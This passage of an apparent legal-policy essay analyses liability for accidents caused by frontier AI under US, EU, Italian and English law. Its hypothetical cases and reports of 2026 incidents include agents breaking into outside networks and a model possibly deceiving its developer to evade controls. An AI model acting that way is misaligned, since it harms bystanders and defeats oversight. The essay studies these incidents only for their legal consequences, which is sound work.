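A compulsory insurance scheme would need a trigger other than a sale. Lawmakers could require insurance before a developer trains, stores or internally runs a model with certain capabilities. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Regulators would then have to estimate the greatest harm a model could plausibly do, and Weil acknowledges that this requires better evaluation methods.

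Insurers would also have to know that the model exists. A nuclear plant is easy to see and can't operate without a licence, but a developer can start using a new model without telling anyone outside the company. Developers would therefore need a duty to notify their insurers before they first use a model and whenever they give it important new powers, such as access to outside networks.

The insurer would then need to check how the developer behaves. Shavell expects insurers to find equipment easier to verify than conduct, such as how well a company trains its operators. An inspector could fairly easily confirm that a test environment has no internet connection, but would find it harder to know whether staff will stop a profitable test when an alarm sounds, as OpenAI's responders failed to do in June 2026. The insurer would need access to logs, employees and records of past alarms, rather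 like the access METR has negotiated at Anthropic, and would need it often because models and their permissions change quickly.

Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses caused by state-backed cyberattacks. If policies for AI developers had a similar exclusion, they might pay nothing in one of the worst theft cases, where a hostile state steals a model's weights and uses them in an attack. A compulsory insurance scheme would have to forbid that exclusion or make the government cover those losses.

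There may be too few AI developers to share the cost of a catastrophic accident. Nuclear operators can spread a large loss over about 95 reactors. If five developers had to provide $200 billion between them, each would owe $40 billion after an accident at any one of them, and some might not have it. If they all used similar methods, one flaw could also cause accidents at several companies at once. Developers who inspected one another would see their competitors' most valuable secrets, so an independent inspector would probably have to inspect them instead.

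### Extinction

No award can compensate for human extinction, because no claimant or court would remain. Compulsory insurance has the same limit, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a loss it will never have to pay for.

Only a payment collected before the harm occurs could make a developer bear some of the cost of risking more harm than it can pay for. Weil's punitive damages could be collected after a near miss, and a government could charge a fee without waiting for one. Both require estimating a probability that nobody can measure, and even a correct fee would leave a developer free to pay it and take the risk. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil thinks regulators may need to approve models in advance, as they do new drugs. Shavell also points to direct regulation and criminal penalties, since the prospect of prison can deter a manager even when the company has no more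 assets to lose.

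## What American statutes add

For accidents outside product use, American legislatures have done a little to make developers take precautions before anyone is hurt, but they have hardly changed what victims may claim afterwards. The main exception is California's section 1714.46, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025; S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would create a federal products liability law for AI. In June 2026, PolicySoup's bill tracker (*AI LEAD Act*, 2025) still listed it as being with the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

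The bill would help the patient's family in the hospital case. It treats every AI system as a product, which would end the argument over whether software counts as one. A developer would be liable for careless design, poor warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the family could claim that the developer had tested too little. Financial losses would count as harm, and the developer could not use its contract with the hospital to limit its liability unreasonably.

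The bill would do much less for the family in the internal-agent case. Its definition of a developer includes a company that makes an AI system for its own commercial use. But someone who complains about a design must ordinarily prove that a safer one was available "at the time of sale or distribution", and the strict liability clause contains the same phrase. This developer never sold or distributed its agent. The family could try an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which requires no proof of a safer alternative, though a judge might well still require a sale. Victims in the theft case would be worse off, because they complain about how the developer stored the weights, and storage isn't part of the design.

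Neither group would lose its existing claims. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give people stronger protection.

### California's transparency law

On the day the senators introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

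SB 53 does not depend on a sale. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

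- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, not counting contractors who test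 it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The internal-agent case qualifies because a loss of control killed someone, even though one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The theft of model weights, however, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a theft early may have no duty under SB 53 to report it while there is still time to prepare for an attack.

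Because the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, but OpenAI could still dispute how much the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe.

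The legislature also found that, although its aim was more transparency, collective safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. The finding alone creates no enforceable duty, but it may help a victim persuade a judge that a developer owes care to strangers while it is developing a model, before any release. Requiring care in proportion to risk also matches the Hand formula.

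Victims can't sue under SB 53. Only the state's Attorney General can seek its penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Each penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with the heaviest duties, and none of the money from penalties goes to the injured. Victims can still bring claims under other laws, because SB 53 expressly preserves those rights and remedies.

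SB 53 may produce useful evidence, but little of it will reach victims directly, because incident reports and summaries of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption doesn't necessarily stop a judge from ordering the developer to hand over its own copies in a lawsuit. SB 53 also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report serious dangers to their managers or the authorities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This objection is most serious for internal use, which the public doesn't see.

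### New York's law and a vetoed bill

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As Ramakrishnan notes, its definition of "critical harm" includes a model's autonomous conduct if that conduct would be a crime under state penal law. An agent's break-in to a power company's network would fit that definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that the state attorney general could sue for penalties. The family in the internal-agent case would still need a claim under ordinary tort law.

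SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly serious harm, and let the Attorney General sue those that didn't. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls it a tort liability bill, though not a strict liability one. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53 includes SB 1047's central duty of care only as a legislative finding.

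### How a safety statute enters a negligence suit

A statute that gives victims no right to sue can still help them prove that a developer was careless. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights required by New York law died in a collision with a car. The state's highest court held that leaving the lights off without an excuse was negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se, and that the jury could not decide otherwise.

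Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), the rule applies only if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The standard illustration is an English case, *Gorris v Scott* (1874). A shipowner left out the pens that a statute required for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost the case because the statute was meant to stop disease from spreading.

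States also differ on how much a violation proves. Many follow the rule in *Martin*. California presumes that the defendant was careless, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it acted as a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have. In some other states, a violation is only evidence of carelessness, which the jury can accept or reject.

The table applies these rules to the internal-agent case, assuming that the developer had published a framework under SB 53.

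| What the developer did | Likely effect in the family's suit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored its framework's rule that staff must review an agent's passwords | A presumption of carelessness, or at least evidence of it | The review would probably have revealed the old password |
| Told the public that it had reviewed the passwords when it hadn't | Evidence that it knew the review mattered | The false statement didn't cause the blackout, but the missing review may have |
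| Sent its quarterly summary a month late | Usually none | The agent would have caused the blackout anyway |

The developer would have two good arguments against the presumption of carelessness, both of which liken the family to the owner of the sheep. The legislature wrote that its aim was transparency, and it defined catastrophes as accidents much larger than this one. The family could reply that SB 53 requires companies to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, and that it treats even one death from a loss of control as a critical safety incident.

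The developer could also object that it wrote the rule itself, whereas most safety statutes set the same standard for everyone. A judge might then treat a breach only as evidence of negligence, as courts generally do when a company breaks its own rules. An objection that victims can't sue under SB 53 would be weaker, because courts often borrow a standard of care from a statute that only officials can enforce.

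Even voluntary standards can affect a negligence suit. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could use one such standard, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, to help decide what counts as reasonable care. A company that ignored a relevant recommendation would have to explain why.

### Why compliance is usually no complete defence

A developer that obeyed every statute may still have been careless. Safety statutes usually set a minimum, so Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) allows a jury to find that a reasonable company would have taken further precautions. SB 53 sets barely any minimum, since developers write their own frameworks. Under a similar rule for product cases in the AI LEAD Act, breaking a relevant safety statute would make a product defective, but compliance alone would not protect a developer from liability.

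California considered giving developers much stronger legal protection for compliance. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of a bill under which private organisations would check AI systems. An early version gave developers a defence to claims for injury or property damage if one of these organisations had certified the model. A later version only presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise. Legislators then removed the presumption too.

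Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI. The provision covers the development and use of AI, so it applies to internal agents as well as products. A favourable audit can help the developer by suggesting that it was careful, while an audit that found an open internet connection would help the plaintiff if nobody closed the connection. Failing to follow one of these standards can't create liability by itself.

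According to the California Senate, the scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It may have little effect in court for some time, because the state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors. Developers may pay their auditors, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

### Federal law that overrides state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal replacement. An executive order can't repeal state tort law, so the wording of any statute Congress passes would matter more to victims.

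A federal law that displaced only state statutes about AI would remove SB 53 but leave negligence law in place, while one that displaced all state "requirements" might remove both. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst during an operation, and the patient sued its manufacturer under New York law. Federal regulators had approved the device, and a federal statute barred states from adding different requirements. The US Supreme Court held that such requirements included duties under state tort law, so the suit failed.

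*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) reached the opposite result. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and became contaminated. Although the federal government had exclusive control over nuclear safety, the Supreme Court allowed her estate to seek punitive damages under state law, because Congress had expected victims to keep their tort claims.

An AI statute could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether negligence claims survive. If Congress abolished them without creating a federal claim, the family in the internal-agent case could get no compensation even if the developer had been plainly careless. Customers might still have contract claims against the developer, but strangers have no contract with it.

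### Punishing a developer for looking

The best argument for regulating developers in advance is that liability can discourage them from studying their own models, because victims can use the results as evidence.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an internal agent tends to break into networks. An agent with this tendency has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, which the developer expects to pay for. If the developer doesn't investigate, its expected cost is $5 million.

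An investigation costs $1 million. If it finds the tendency, a $10 million repair will reduce the chance of an accident to 2 per cent. Investigating therefore costs the developer $4 million on average:

- $1 million for the investigation
- $1 million for the repair, which is a 10 per cent chance of spending $10 million
- $2 million for accidents that happen despite the repair.

Now suppose a jury would add $2 billion in punitive damages if the records showed that the developer had known about the tendency and kept using the agent. The expected cost of accidents after the repair rises from $2 million to $6 million, so investigating costs $8 million in all. The developer saves $3 million by not investigating, even though investigating would make everyone else safer.

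Companies in other industries face the same temptation, but Ramakrishnan points out that regulators often require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test their products or disclose dangers. AI developers face much weaker rules. The problem is also more serious for AI, because society depends on a few developers to discover risks that nobody understands well. He thinks better information about those risks is plausibly the most urgent need in governing frontier AI.

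Strict liability would only partly solve the problem, because proof of bad conduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

He also warns that after an accident, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may gamble on a project that could earn enough to save it, because it has little left to lose. For an AI company, that could mean racing to build a more powerful model. A promised government rescue might not prevent this, since the company's managers could still lose their jobs and fortunes.

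Legislatures could reverse some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer wrongfully injures someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or failing to hire competent independent investigators. Directors who failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. In the example, a large enough penalty for not investigating would make the investigation worthwhile. But he doubts these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent people the power to check.

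SB 53 partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to report on their assessments of it. But each company decides in its own framework how thorough those assessments are, and nobody has to inspect them.

### The case for relying on liability

In a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, because people understood AI safety too poorly to write detailed rules and because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He has since changed his mind because those capabilities are now emerging, although he still thinks people understand AI safety poorly. He names Weil as a scholar who disagrees with him about how much liability can do.

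His earlier argument still has some force. A regulator has to know which precautions to demand, while a developer threatened with liability can use its own knowledge to choose them. A rule about test environments might have missed the package service that OpenAI's agents misused, but a negligence suit can cover a weakness that no official thought of. SB 53's disclosure rules had been in force for months when the accidents of 2026 happened, and they didn't prevent them. That is little evidence about whether stronger regulation, such as compulsory inspections, would have done so.

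Liability also compensates people, which a civil penalty doesn't. A reader who replied to Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional argued that when a careless developer injures someone with whom it has no contract, either the developer or the victim must bear the loss. Leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice, and the developer could have prevented the accident much more easily. If lawsuits cost too much, the reader added, legislatures should make them cheaper rather than abolish the claim.

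Ball is less confident that liability prevents catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to ignore extreme losses instead of paying for precautions against them. This supports using regulation for the largest risks, but it isn't a reason to take negligence claims away from the victims of smaller accidents.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

Some proposals would reduce liability for developers that let outsiders check their work. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "carrot". A developer that accepts independent audits and discloses its practices would receive immunity, so it could be open about problems without helping people sue it. The "stick" is ordinary tort liability, and the "net" is a fund that would compensate victims regardless of fault.

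Ball outlines two ways to offer developers protection from liability. They could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on their liability. Or they could earn protection by following best practices written by the industry or a standards body, and a company that preferred its own methods could go without the protection. Kierans and colleagues suggest a cap on liability, modelled on the one for nuclear power, to persuade developers to seek federal certification. Illinois's SB 3444 would require less, since a developer could gain protection largely by publishing safety reports.

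Immunity is harder to justify for accidents outside product use than for product harm. A hospital can refuse to buy a model or negotiate a warranty, but a patient who depends on the power grid has no say in what the developer runs. She would lose her claim because of an audit she knew nothing about, and that audit might have missed the dangerous activity. In its spring 2026 security campaign, Anthropic overlooked the evaluations its contractors ran, and an auditor who examined only the public model would learn little about an internal agent with wider permissions. Complete immunity would also give the developer less reason to fix whatever the auditor missed.

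A compensation fund alongside immunity would at least pay the patient's family. The fund would have to charge riskier developers more to preserve their incentive to be careful, which raises the same problems of inspection and pricing as compulsory insurance.

A smaller concession could deal more directly with developers' fear of investigating risks. A legislature could bar punitive damages for a risk that the developer had found, reported to an independent auditor and made a reasonable effort to fix, while leaving victims' claims for compensation intact. In the earlier example, investigating would again cost the developer $4 million, compared with $5 million for not investigating.

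## European and English law

In the internal-agent case, an American family has no product liability claim because the developer never sold or distributed its agent. But in the European Union, a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product that it used but never sold. English law still requires that the product was supplied to someone, and it generally doesn't treat software alone as a product.

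### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on defective products, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their own laws into line with it. Some may be late. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as still at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

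The new rules cover products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. Many commentaries give the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date.

Software is a product under the new Directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. Pure information, such as an e-book or bare source code, is not a product. A developer might argue that model weights are also just information, but a court would probably reject that argument because the weights function as a program when a computer runs them.

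The victim must prove that the product lacked the safety people were entitled to expect or the law required, and that this caused her loss, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary circumstances. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. The second resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. In most cases the manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter if an AI system had a dangerous tendency that no test would have revealed.

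The Directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim for some losses. Those who take over an individual's claim, such as heirs, can also claim. The table applies these limits to a blackout caused by an internal agent, assuming for now that the Directive covers the agent.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies when a ventilator stops | Yes | Death and injury are covered |
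| Food spoils in a family's freezer | Yes | The food is private property |
| Food spoils in a shop's freezer | No | The shopkeeper uses it only for business |
| The grid operator's transformer burns out | No | The operator is a company |
| The agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes | The data are not for professional use |
| A waiter loses a week's wages | No | The loss doesn't follow from injury or damage to his property |

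The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity, so whether the Directive covers a model with openly released weights may depend, as in the United States, on why the developer released them.

### Whether a developer's own use counts

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. Putting it into service means using it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market.

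The hospital case is straightforward because the developer sold the model. The patient's family could claim for the death, and the developer could not use its contract with the hospital to limit what it owes them. It also could not avoid liability by showing that the flaw came from a later update, if it controlled that update.

In the internal-agent case, the family has a good argument from the Directive's wording. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product "for their own use", and putting a product into service requires using it but not supplying it to anyone. A developer that runs an agent to reduce its electricity bill is using it in the course of business. Read literally, the Directive would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness, even though it never sold the agent.

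The developer could reply that the definition of putting into service covers use "in return for payment or free of charge", a phrase that makes more sense if one party provides the product to another. But this reading would give the words about own use little effect.

The location of the agent is a greater obstacle, because the first use has to be in the EU. Suppose an American company runs the agent in a Californian data centre, and the agent enters the German power grid. The more natural reading is that the company used the agent in California and the harm occurred in Germany, though the family could argue that the agent was at work in Germany. On the first reading, the same agent would be covered if the company ran it from an office in Munich, although the danger to the German grid would be the same.

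A test before release is also less likely to count as a product's first use. The developer would argue that testing is part of making the product. The organisations whose systems the agents entered in 2026 could not have claimed in any case, because only human beings can claim.

Victims in the theft case would have more difficulty. If the developer had neither released the model nor used it in the EU, it would have a complete defence. If it had done either, the victims could point out that cybersecurity is relevant to whether a product is defective, and that a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. But these rules fit a hacker who exploits a weakness in a customer's copy of the software better than a thief who copies weights from the developer's servers. The thief exploits the way the company stored the weights, and the stolen model may then work exactly as designed.

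### What remains for national law

The Directive leaves in place national claims that rest on something other than a defective product, including claims for carelessness and for dangerous activities. Italian law allows both. Under article 2043 of the Civil Code, a person who intentionally or carelessly causes unjust harm must pay for it. Article 2050 is more useful to victims because a person who causes harm through a dangerous activity must pay unless he proves that he took every suitable measure to prevent it.

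Italy's Article 2050 lies between American negligence and strict liability. A developer can avoid liability by proving that it took care, so the family in the internal-agent case would not need to find out what went wrong inside the company. They would have to persuade the judge that running the agent was dangerous, either by nature or because of the means used. They would not have to show that the activity was uncommon, which is a consideration under the American rules on abnormally dangerous activities. Running an agent that can reach outside networks seems a fair candidate, while storing weights is a harder case.

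These rules could also apply to an American developer, because EU law usually applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. An Italian victim might still have trouble collecting compensation in the United States.

Italy has made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives them access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to sue the liability insurer directly.

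### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims throughout the EU. It would have applied only to fault-based claims, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, so it would not have introduced strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. This presumption would have covered all AI systems, not only high-risk ones (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

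This presumption addressed the difficulty Weil and Herbosch see in linking a skipped test to an agent's actions. A court could have presumed that skipping the test influenced the agent's behaviour if that was reasonably likely, and the developer would then have had to disprove it.

An agent that manages electricity bills is probably not a high-risk system, so the family would still have had to prove the carelessness, perhaps with little access to the company's records. This limit matters more in much of continental Europe than in the United States, where discovery is broad. The proposal would have done little in the theft case, because the thief's instructions explain what the model did.

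Political support for the proposal was weak. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a study for Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, while the consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The formal notice followed in October.

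The accidents of 2026 reopened the debate over AI liability rules. The debate now includes harm during testing and before commercial release, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Lawmakers disagree about bringing the rules back, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties on which the Commission's president relies are divided.

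### The AI Act before release

The EU's AI Act regulates developers directly, but it excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For AI systems, entering service includes the developer's own use in the EU. But most of the demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as safety components of a power grid, and the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

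General-purpose models have separate rules, which usually apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. The AI Act's preamble suggests that these rules don't cover purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that cuts off someone's electricity arguably affects that person's rights, so this exception wouldn't apply.

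Developers have wider duties for models covered by these rules that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must assess and reduce risks arising from development as well as use, and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. It asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires companies to report a theft only if someone has died or been injured.

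The code therefore covers some testing, but mainly of models that will be sold in Europe. It is doubtful whether the Act covers a model its developer never intends to release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used such a model.

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, and any fines go to public authorities. A breach may still help a victim who sues under national law. Italian law, for example, treats the violation of a safety rule as a form of fault, although the victim must still show that the violation caused the harm. In a product liability claim, a court must presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of damage. Breaking the code would not trigger this presumption, because the code is voluntary, but a judge could treat it as evidence of carelessness.

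### England

The new Directive doesn't apply in England, which still has the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, and pure software is unlikely to count as goods, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. In the hospital case, the patient's family could sue under the Act if the model was built into a machine that delivers drugs, but probably not if the hospital bought the model as pure software.

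English hospitals can't delegate their duty to treat patients safely. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, discussed this duty in a July 2026 statement on liability for AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a hospital would probably be liable for harm caused by an AI tool even if it had chosen the tool carefully. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the developer. The statement doesn't bind judges, but they are likely to consider it.

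The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the government, proposed in October 2026 that AI systems and other software should count as products however the supplier delivers them. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

Even this reform would probably leave an AI agent that a company uses only internally outside the Act. A producer has a defence if it never supplied the product to anyone else, and the Law Commission proposes to keep the existing defences with some updates. The Commission's wider definition of supply would cover downloads, but its main proposals don't mention a company's own use. English law would then treat an internal agent much as American law does, while EU law might treat it as a product.

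Victims of accidents outside product use would have few alternatives to a negligence claim. The taskforce thinks no one is vicariously liable for an AI's acts, and the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* doesn't cover personal injury. A shop that closed during the blackout but suffered no physical damage couldn't recover its lost income in negligence, just as the auctioneers in *Weller* couldn't recover theirs.

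The taskforce's view of autonomous agents favours the patient's family. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a developer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The family would still have to prove carelessness, so this falls short of strict liability. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, developers are generally liable to strangers only for negligence or deliberate fault. If the developer had failed to keep records, the court could draw inferences in the family's favour.

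Liability is harder to establish when the model was stolen. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its model unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and didn't use it. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some knives will be used in crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because an AI model could do far more damage than a knife.

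An example from *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987) fits the theft of model weights better. Lord Goff imagined a villager who is widely known to keep a large stock of fireworks in an unlocked shed, and boys who break in and burn down a neighbour's house. He thought the villager might well be liable. In the case itself, intruders had set fire to an empty cinema, and the owners were not liable because they had no reason to expect it. People harmed by a stolen model would therefore need evidence that the developer knew how dangerous the model was and how easily someone could take it.
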